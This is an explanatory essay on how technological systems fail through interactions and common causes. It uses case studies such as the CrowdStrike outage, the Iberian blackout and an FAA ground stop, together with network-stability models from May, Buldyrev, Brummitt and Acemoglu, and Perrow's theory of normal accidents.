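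Each party's share of the blame is less clear. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price before slower traders could. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to push prices down that day by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned these orders. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

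Regulators gave individual shares and funds automatic pauses, like the one that had worked for the E-mini, but these had a side effect of their own. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. Most such products are funds that hold baskets of shares. A preliminary SEC study found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the volatility worse. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they cannot easily do this when trading in the fund keeps stopping.

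### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Attackers change their methods constantly, so companies buy security software that updates itself, often several times a day. CrowdStrike sells one of the most widely used programs of this kind. In February 2024 it released a version with a new detection feature that was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it.

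According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. Unlike earlier updates, this one required the program to look at the 21st item in a list, which was past the list's end. Because the program runs in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each machine. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

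Faults interacted inside each computer. CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of the mismatched numbers, a missing safeguard against reading past the end of a list, and a missing test. Fixing any one of the three would have prevented the crashes. But the crashed computers did not affect one another, so the case as a whole is mainly one of common cause. The total harm was the harm to one computer multiplied by the number that received the file. The company's early note, *Technical Details*, says that Linux and Mac computers did not use the file and were unaffected, although many of them shared offices and networks with Windows machines that went down.

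The cascading failures happened afterwards, in the organisations that relied on the computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, more than its competitors, because its software for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes.

Links between the computers mattered less than how many ran the same software and received the file at about the same time. CrowdStrike had been testing new versions of its program in stages but sent this type of file to everyone at once. It has since begun sending such files to a small group first and waiting to see what happens, and it lets customers choose to receive them later. Had it done so earlier, the same faulty update might have crashed only a few thousand machines. However, customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

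### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Grid operators have to match supply to demand and keep voltage within limits. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little electricity produce reactive power, which raises the voltage.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Their 472-page final report appeared on 20 March 2026. The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

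| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows in Spain and Portugal begin to swing back and forth |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower swing involves much of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large Spanish wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
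| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

In the half hour before the collapse, the remedy for one problem helped cause another. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside the country, but this left many lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. When voltage had dipped during the swings, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to decide to switch on each of the others and then do it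 manually, and there was no time.

Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. This is simple and predictable on an ordinary day, but when a plant cuts its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, and the voltage rises. If the voltage rises far enough, safety devices disconnect other plants to protect their equipment. Those plants then stop absorbing reactive power too, which raises the voltage further.

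The grid had little margin to absorb the voltage rise. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer disconnected, which was within even Portugal's limit. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, but the rules set no financial penalty for this.

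The panel concluded that none of these weaknesses would have caused a collapse alone, which makes the blackout the clearest example of interaction among the four cases. Its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. Inertia is the steadying effect of heavy spinning machinery in conventional power stations, so this finding counts against the popular explanation that the grid failed because wind and solar plants had replaced too many of these machines. Wind and solar plants did contribute to the blackout, through the way the rules required their owners to run them.

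The automatic defence plans in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. Their designers had expected a shortage of electricity, which can be corrected by disconnecting some customers. Disconnecting customers cannot stop excess voltage, and can add to it, because their equipment also absorbs reactive power. More than 50 million people lost their supply. Digital Substation, a trade website, puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries.

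Spain's links to other countries spread the blackout to Portugal but later helped to restore power. Portugal had a stricter voltage limit than Spain, and none of its plants disconnected before 12:33:18, but its grid went down with Spain's a few seconds later. Safety devices cut the lines at the French border, and the rest of Europe carried on normally apart from a small area of southern France. Engineers could not restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations, so they brought in power from neighbouring areas, some of it originally from France and Morocco. Portugal had its whole grid back at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00.

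How officials classify such events also affects how well anyone can count them. A Spanish blog post that reproduces part of the final report, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it records a blackout in Spain but no voltage violation there. None of the earlier swings counted as a violation either. Anyone searching the records for early signs of this kind of failure would have to look for events below the official thresholds.

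### The air traffic ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, is moving its data network from copper telephone lines to optical fibre because the copper is getting harder to maintain. Its contractor, L3Harris, had completed more than 70% of the move across thousands of sites, mostly without interruptions.

On 21 October technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and they tried again on 13 November. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals began to drop in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country. Its engineers found roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and traced them to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris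 blocked traffic from both places, the network stabilised, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Lars Hanson reports in Newsweek (*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026) that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them caused directly by the ground stop.

In an explanation published on 30 November, L3Harris said that two types of router on the network were incompatible, and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. As a result, the network had more messages than it could handle. Routers constantly exchange messages to set up connections and agree on routes. A router that cannot establish a stable connection may keep trying, and each attempt makes work for other equipment. Older equipment busy with these attempts can delay or drop the radar and radio data it is supposed to carry. L3Harris did not say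 why the fibre made the problem worse. A faster line may have delivered the attempts faster than old equipment could process them, but that is a guess.

MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House committee a different account the next day. Bedford said the fibre line itself had a fault, which made the new router hard to configure. The technician did not know about the fault and "forced it through", which set off the flood on a backup copper line.

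Both accounts involve a new router, a fibre line and a flood of messages, but they differ on whether the fibre was faulty. In L3Harris's version, the switch to fibre aggravated a problem between routers, and the line itself may have been sound. In Bedford's, the line was defective, and a person's decision to go ahead turned the defect into a national failure. Both could be right if, for example, a router that kept losing its connection over bad fibre switched repeatedly to the copper line, and a second type of router responded badly each time. Nobody has published network records that would settle the question.

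All the parties also have reasons to stress some causes over others. L3Harris's statement doesn't mention El Dorado or Amarillo. Juniper, which made the routers, says that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) contrasts his account with Bedford's, though both men accepted that the FAA shared responsibility. Another ABC News report, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), says the department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. Any account of the cause is provisional until that investigation is finished.

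Even so, the ground stop looks like a true interaction. L3Harris had done similar work at thousands of sites without causing anything similar, so installing a router or moving a circuit to fibre was evidently not enough to cause it alone. There was also a common cause, because the 17 centres shared one network. Controllers reported trouble on their backup lines as well as their main ones, and a backup line gives little protection if the same flood can reach both.

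On more than 60 other Juniper routers, the FAA switched off the function that had produced the flood, and it stopped installing more of them. On 2 December Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no announcement that installation had restarted, and L3Harris had not said whether the manufacturer had supplied the software change it wanted. The pause is sensible, but it keeps some sites longer on the old equipment, which was being replaced because it was hard to maintain. The FAA had some warning of this kind of failure in 2009, when a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights.

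### How quickly people noticed, understood and repaired the failures

The times in the next table run from the first visible trouble, or for the CrowdStrike case from the release of the update.

| | Spread stopped after | Service largely back after | Main report published after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash | 13 minutes in futures, about half an hour in shares | 36 minutes | 5 months |
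| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | 10 days | 18 days |
| Iberian blackout | 84 seconds | 15½ hours | 11 months |
| Ground stop | Less than 4¾ hours | 4¾ hours, with later delays | None after 19 days |

Researchers took ten years to recognise the harm from diclofenac and about forty-four to recognise the harm from CFCs. In these four failures, everyone knew within minutes that something was wrong, and investigators had a good explanation of three of them in less than a year. Computer logs helped, and whoever had caused the trouble could often undo it. CrowdStrike was able to withdraw a file in 78 minutes, which is impossible with CFCs already in the stratosphere. None of the four did nearly as much damage to health as arsenic in wells or the loss of vultures.

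The difference is smaller if we measure the lag from when people adopted the technology. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for five months. Spanish wind and solar plants had been running under the fixed-proportion rule for years, and the E-mini had been trading electronically since 1997. These weaknesses did no visible damage until a particular combination of conditions occurred, so people had little reason to look for them.

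The speed of each failure also affected who could stop it. Staff at CrowdStrike and L3Harris had time to find the source and cut it off. In the stock market and on the Iberian grid, only automatic devices could act fast enough, and engineers had to choose the right ones beforehand. The exchange's five-second pause suited the crisis in futures, but Spain and Portugal's defence plans were designed for a different emergency.

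Repairing the specific fault was usually quick. CrowdStrike added the missing safeguard to its program within a week, and by 27 July it had checked that no other feature had the same mismatch. Wider weaknesses take longer to fix because many organisations have to act. The Iberian panel found that the causes closely resembled those of a grid failure in south-eastern Europe in 2024, and it had to extend two recommendations from that investigation to cover rapid rises in voltage. Its own recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

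## Mathematical models of connection and failure

Case histories cannot show whether more connection should make harmful interactions more common. Helbing asserted that more connection makes extreme events more frequent, but gave no derivation. Other researchers have tried to derive such results from explicit assumptions. Connection does harm in some of their models and helps in others, mostly because the models differ in their assumptions about what travels along a link and whether the node at the other end can absorb it.

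### Counting pairs

A set of n technologies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. If new technologies arrive at a steady rate and the side effects of each take the same time to discover, the number in use whose side effects are still unknown equals the arrival rate multiplied by that time. Similarly, if two customers enter a shop each minute and each stays ten minutes, there are twenty customers inside. The figures below are invented.

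| | Slow pace | Double the pace | Double the pace, half the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies a year | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Lag in years | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Technologies not yet understood | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Pairs among them | 780 | 3,160 | 780 |

Doubling the pace at which new technologies arrive roughly quadruples the number of poorly understood pairs, and many warnings about rapid innovation rely on this arithmetic. At a steady pace, however, the number stays constant, because four technologies become familiar each year as four more arrive. It rises only if the pace increases or technologies take longer to become familiar, and faster learning can offset a faster pace.

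New technologies can also interact with old ones. If 1,000 familiar technologies are already in use, 40 new ones form 40,000 pairs with them, and 80 new ones form 80,000. Because these mixed pairs far outnumber the pairs between new technologies, doubling the new technologies only slightly more than doubles the total number of pairs that include a new one, from 40,780 to 83,160.

All this assumes that every pair of technologies is equally likely to meet and to do harm, which is a weak assumption. A hearing aid and a crop spray, for example, will almost never affect each other. If each technology meets only five others, there are 100 pairs that meet among 40 technologies and 200 among 80, so the number per technology stays the same. Counting therefore supports the claim that the number of harmful interactions will rise as technologies multiply, but the rate per technology rises only if each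 one also meets more of the others. Counting does not measure how bad the worst case could be or what share of all failures involve interactions.

### May's stability condition

Until the 1970s most ecologists thought that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, traces the modern form of this view to Robert MacArthur, who argued in 1955 that a food web is more stable when energy can take many routes through it. In 1972 Robert May, an Australian physicist turned ecologist, showed that complexity alone could make a system less stable.

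May imagined n species in balance. Without the others' effects, each would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance, at a rate May set to 1. He let each species affect any other with probability C, the share of possible links that exist. Each effect had a random strength, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size of σ (the standard deviation).

A rough argument gives the result. About nC others push on each species. If they all pushed the same way, the total push would be about nC times σ. Because the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number. A small disturbance dies out if this total is weaker than the self-correction:

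σ√(nC) < 1

The full derivation uses a square table, or matrix, of all the effects. The matrix's eigenvalues give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. For a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(nC) centred on −1. The system is stable only if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, so that every pattern shrinks.

Suppose 10% of the possible links in a system exist. With 100 parts, √(nC) is √10, or about 3.16, so the interaction strength must stay below about 0.32 for the system to be stable. With 1,000 parts, √(nC) is 10, and the strength must stay below 0.1. A system with a strength of 0.2 is therefore stable at 100 parts but unstable at 1,000. The change comes at 250 parts and is very sharp in large systems.

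The limit on link strength falls here because each part has more links, not because the system has more parts. At 10% connected, each part has about 10 links in the smaller system and 100 in the larger. If each part kept only 10 links as the system grew to 1,000 parts, the share connected would fall to 1% and the limit would still be 0.32. May's condition therefore implies that adding links to each part without weakening them can destabilize a system. People who cite it against large systems in general leave out this dependence on links per part.

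An unstable system doesn't return to its old balance, but it may settle into another one. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) describes a common way to build a stable model by starting with too many species and letting some die out until the rest can live together. Existing ecosystems have been through something similar, and so have technical systems whose engineers removed the combinations that failed. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) accordingly treats May's system as a counterexample to the old belief and a baseline for comparison, but not as a description of nature.

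Strictly speaking, May's condition supports none of the four versions of the claim about frequency. An engineer can use it to work out when a balance cannot last, but not how many failures to expect in a year or how large they will be.

### Links that are not random

Links between real species follow patterns. For example, more rabbits help foxes, but more foxes harm rabbits. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) worked out how such patterns change May's limit by keeping the typical strengths of the effects the same and changing only how positive and negative effects were paired.

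With an interaction strength of 0.5 and 10% of possible links present, a random system loses stability at 40 species. A system made up entirely of predator–prey pairs loses it at 304, and one with a random mixture of pairs that help each other and pairs that harm each other loses it at 15. These thresholds differ because of feedback. More rabbits lead to more foxes, which then reduce the number of rabbits, whereas two species that help each other magnify any change. The published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* adds that tight coupling between predators and prey can keep a predator–prey system stable at any size and complexity.

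Making the systems more realistic did not always make them more stable. In simulations with another set of values, predator–prey systems with up to 482 species were stable at least half the time. When Allesina and Tang arranged the links as in two standard models of food webs, this limit fell to 417 species for one and 202 for the other, still above the limit of 72 for random systems.

Systems in which every effect is positive have the strictest stability limit as they grow, because the effects don't cancel each other. By Allesina and Tang's formula, if 10% of the possible connections exist, the strength of the effects must stay below about 0.13 with 100 parts and 0.013 with 1,000. That is a tenfold drop, compared with a threefold drop in May's limit. Infrastructure failures often resemble this case. A power cut seldom improves telephone service, and in the Iberian blackout each plant that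 disconnected raised the voltage for the rest. Markets have more effects that balance each other, since a high price usually attracts sellers, though this balancing fails in some crashes.

Thorne separates each pair of effects into a balanced and an unbalanced part. If the prey adds 5 to the predator's growth and the predator takes 4 from the prey's, the balanced part is 4.5 each way and the imbalance is 0.5. Under Thorne's simplest test, only the imbalances can destabilise the system, and only if together they overcome its weakest self-correction. A very large exchange between two species can therefore be harmless. Because growth alone doesn't determine whether a system is stable, Thorne proposes asking which structures keep it stable as it grows.

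Other work relaxes May's remaining assumptions. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) points out that May assumed every part responds at the same speed, which is unlikely in practice, and finds that differences in speed can keep some very complex systems stable. *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2020) replaces the random matrix with one derived from more realistic equations, and concludes that large complex systems often must be stable. After fifty years of such results, it isn't safe to infer from May that a growing network of technologies will become unstable without first measuring how strong its links are and whether they correct or magnify disturbances.

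### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2010 and led to many further studies.

In the model, each node (a station or a computer) has random links to others in its own network. Each station also depends on one computer, and that computer depends on it. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main cluster of its own network.

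Suppose an accident destroys some of the stations. The computers they supplied go down. Other stations that are now cut off from the main cluster of the power network also stop, and so do their computers. Because the communication network has different links from the power network, the loss of these computers disconnects more computers from that network's main cluster. This shuts down more stations, and failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail or none are left.

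The outcome depends on the average number of links per node, called the average degree. A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as the surviving share of nodes is above 1 divided by the average degree. For the coupled pair, the threshold is 2.4554 divided by the average degree. At an average degree of 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.614, so a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before its main cluster disappears, but the pair can lose only about 39%. The model's equations give the following results for very large networks with an average degree of 4.

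| Nodes destroyed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the pair falls from 46% to zero when the initial damage rises by five percentage points. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes this abrupt collapse as the distinguishing feature of interdependent networks. The collapse is abrupt because a small working core can survive in a single network but not in two interdependent ones. A small cluster of power stations may be connected, but its partners in the communication network are scattered too far apart to stay connected there. At an average degree of 4, a shared core needs at least about 31% of the nodes to sustain itself.

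An operator might not see the collapse coming. With 40% of the nodes destroyed, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds. The losses then slow to about 1.4 percentage points a round, so the system could seem to be stabilizing, but they later speed up again and no nodes are working after the fifteenth round.

A few hubs with very many links help a single network withstand random damage, but they can make a pair of coupled networks more vulnerable to it. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. For a given average number of links per node, a network with hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easy to cut off.

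This model supports the worst-case version of the four claims, since the same initial damage can do far more harm to coupled networks than to a single one. It does not estimate how often such damage occurs, and few accidents destroy 40% of all power stations. After a loss of 20%, the coupled networks do almost as well as the single one.

The assumptions are also severe. Every node depends completely on one partner, there are no batteries or manual controls, and a group of nodes cut off from the main cluster cannot run by itself. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion text, also examines networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. If few enough of them do, the networks break up gradually, as a single network does. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues modelled how electricity actually flows and let the communication network help operators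 control a cascade. In all but their most extreme case, closer coupling made the power grid less vulnerable.

### Neighbours that take the excess load

In Buldyrev's model, a link between networks only makes one node depend on another, so it can only do harm. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) let links carry load instead. They used the sandpile model, which physicists invented in 1987 to study avalanches. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on random nodes. Each node can hold one grain fewer than it has links. When one more arrives, the node topples and sends a grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Most avalanches are small, but a few spread across the whole network.

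The main simulations joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network, and some also had a link to the other network. A cascade counted as large if at least half the nodes in a network toppled. As the share of nodes with outside links rose from almost zero to about 7.5%, the chance of a large cascade in a given network fell by about 70%, but it rose again as the share increased further.

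A few links to a neighbouring network help because they divert load to it, and it can usually absorb that load. With many links, the diverted load returns more easily, and large cascades that start in the neighbouring network also spread across. Each added link also lets the nodes at its ends hold more load before they topple, so more load is available to spread when a cascade starts.

The number of outside links that is best for one network is not best for the pair, because the largest cascades across both networks grew slightly as outside links increased. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version in which nodes exchanged an inside link for an outside one, so that the total number of links stayed the same. The largest cascades then hardly grew, which suggests that the earlier growth came mainly from the additional load the system could hold rather than from the paths between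 the networks. Their earlier paper, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), found that avalanches large in both networks at once were more frequent when the two were linked.

Small cascades, those that toppled no more than about 50 nodes, became steadily more frequent as outside links increased. An operator who cut links to prevent small failures would therefore have more large ones. The operators of two connected networks may also have conflicting interests. When one network had three inside links per node and the other four, large cascades were rarest in the smaller-capacity network when about 5% of nodes were linked to the outside, and in the larger-capacity network when about 30% were.

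In a single model, adding links makes small failures more frequent and the worst failure of the whole system larger, while large failures in one network become rarer at first and then more frequent. Whether the model supports the general claim that connection increases failure therefore depends on which failures are meant and how many links there are to begin with.

The researchers also tried the model on two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. They ran it with no links, with the existing eight, and with sixteen. Large cascades within a grid were smaller when there were more links, which suggests that these two grids are in the range where adding links helps. This is weak evidence about actual blackouts, because sand in the model moves equally to every neighbour, whereas electricity follows physical laws and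 operators can redirect it.

The same grids are very different from the networks in Buldyrev's model. One of them works with an average of 2.4 links per node, but by Buldyrev's formula, two coupled random networks with so few links would have no working core even before any damage.

### Banks that share losses

Economists had a similar disagreement about banks that borrow from many others. Some argued that the failure of such a bank spreads the losses thinly among its lenders, while others argued that it harms more of them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that both can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

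Their model has n identical banks that have lent to one another. Each earns an amount a in a normal year and must first pay v to senior creditors, such as depositors, staff and the tax office, which leaves a − v to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. If it cannot repay the other banks in full, they may fail too. The critical loss is n(a − v), the total that all n banks would have to spare in a normal year.

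Suppose, using invented figures, that ten banks each earn 11 and owe 10 to senior creditors. Each has 1 to spare, so the critical loss is 10, the total they can spare together. The banks also owe one another large sums. The next table shows how many banks fail when one of them loses 8 or 10.5.

| Pattern of lending | Loss of 8 | Loss of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes all the others equally | 1 | 10 |
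| Each bank owes only the next one in a ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, evenly linked inside | 5 | 5 |

A loss of 8 uses up the stricken bank's spare 1 and leaves it 7 short. If it owes all the others equally, each of the nine loses about 0.78, which its own spare 1 covers. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole 7, uses its spare 1 and passes on a shortfall of 6, and the chain continues until six banks besides the first have failed. A loss of 10.5 leaves the stricken bank 9.5 short. The other nine have only 9 to spare between them, so with dense links all ten fail. The separate groups limit the damage to five banks in both cases, although dense links would have kept it to one when the loss was 8.

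Which pattern is better depends on how often each size of loss occurs. Suppose that over some period there are twenty losses of 8 and one of 10.5, and that the banks recover fully after each loss. The densely linked banks have 30 failures, 9 of them passed on from another bank. The separate groups have 105, 84 of them passed on. The densely linked banks have fewer failures, a lower failure rate per bank and a smaller share of failures due to contagion, but their worst case is twice as large. If losses of 10.5 were as common as losses of 8, the separate groups would have fewer failures as well as a smaller worst case.

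This model supports the worst-case version of the claim, but for small shocks it contradicts the versions about number and rate. In the model, the danger can also grow without any new links. If a common cause hits two banks at once, the critical loss for each is half as large. Spreading the same total debt over more lenders can make banks safer, but if all the banks owe one another more, the system becomes more fragile whatever the pattern of lending.

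The separate groups do better after a large shock partly because the failed banks' depositors and other senior creditors take losses that would otherwise fall on the other banks. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as a gain because each surviving bank can finish a valuable project, though depositors might disagree. The model leaves out government rescues, which reduce contagion, and panic selling, in which banks damage one another by driving down the price of assets they all own. Panic selling can spread losses between banks that have never lent to each other, so separate groups would protect them less than the table suggests.

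### Nearly separable systems

Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, argued earlier that most complex systems are not densely linked. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he has to put down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If Hora is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

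If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, Tempus's chance of finishing a watch he starts is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 44 in a million. Hora finishes nine out of ten of the units he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which does not change the argument. Complex things made of stable units appear much sooner than those that have to come together all at once, so most existing complex things should have such units.

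Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to do so. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and affects the others in the long run only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the rooms' temperatures will change over days.

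The walls slow the spread of heat but do not stop it. In a fast failure, the delay gives people in the next room time to act, which they would not have in one of Perrow's tightly coupled systems. The walls are less useful against slow harms, such as the damage from CFCs, which had decades to mix through the whole atmosphere. They also do not protect against a common cause, such as the same faulty heater in every room.

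May's paper gives a numerical example of the benefit. At the interaction strength he used, a system of 12 species with 15% of the possible links has almost no chance of being stable, but arranging the same number of links inside three separate groups of four species raises the chance to 35%. However, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a later review, reports that modularity stabilises such systems only moderately and only under some conditions. *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) describes simulations in which modularity helped food webs but harmed networks of species that benefit one another, such as plants and the insects that pollinate them.

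Simon's argument counts against a rising rate of interactions, because in a nearly separable system each new technology interacts with only the few others in its own unit. As long as the divisions between units last, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of technologies, as in the case where each interacts with five others. Simon thought systems in which everything affects everything else about equally were rare, and gave examples from chemistry, business firms and trade between industries to support this. He allowed one exception in the economy, consumer spending, which is strongly linked to most other parts.

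The watchmaker story explains why modular systems appear but doesn't show that they stay modular. Once a watch is running, nobody gains by joining its units more closely, whereas a company can often save money by connecting two systems or by buying from the same supplier as everyone else. Simon also noticed that telephone wires, like nerve cells, allow strong interactions over long distances, so distance no longer keeps two things separate. He wrote this seven years before engineers sent the first message over the ARPANET, which grew into the internet.

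## The dispute over whether organisations can keep complex systems safe

Most mathematical models of failure leave out the people who run a system, even though those people may spot trouble early or redesign the system after an accident. Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no amount of care will prevent every serious accident. Researchers at Berkeley replied with field studies of organisations that ran dangerous equipment for years with very few accidents.

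### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow set out the theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called accidents "normal" when they follow from a system's design, however well people run it, even if they are rare.

Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to such accidents. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), a system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can show up as trouble in the other. An assembly line is mostly linear, since a breakdown halfway along has obvious effects further down and few anywhere else. Tight coupling, in Perrow's account, includes a lack of time, slack, and substitutes for a missing part or a failed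 method. Perrow charted many kinds of system on these two dimensions.

| | Mostly linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, railways, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A mistake in a university may have odd effects, but people have time to reverse it. Nobody can stop the water when a dam gives way, but everyone understands what has happened. Only in the top right group do small failures combine in confusing ways and spread before anyone has worked them out. Perrow called the result a system accident, and accepted that such accidents are rare compared with those in which a single part fails. May's stability condition depends on the number and strength of links, whereas Perrow's theory also depends on what operators can understand in the time they have.

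These systems are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, because nobody has time to confer, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and concluded that societies should abandon some technologies and make others simpler and less tightly coupled.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor to a second circuit of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second circuit stopped. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, which follows Perrow's account, a false signal probably stopped them after about a cup of water leaked from a seal.

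Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. All four failures happened within thirteen seconds.

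Over the next 140 minutes, about 120,000 litres of cooling water escaped through the valve. The operators saw the pressure fall in the reactor while the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that needs some steam to cushion the pipes against shocks. They had learned in training not to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. Someone who had just arrived worked out the problem about two hours in, but roughly half of the core melted. Perrow pointed out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

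The misleading light had been added because the same valve had failed once before, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes the light as a cheap fix for that problem. After the accident, experts told operators to keep the emergency water running. This proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the experts went back to something close to the old instructions.

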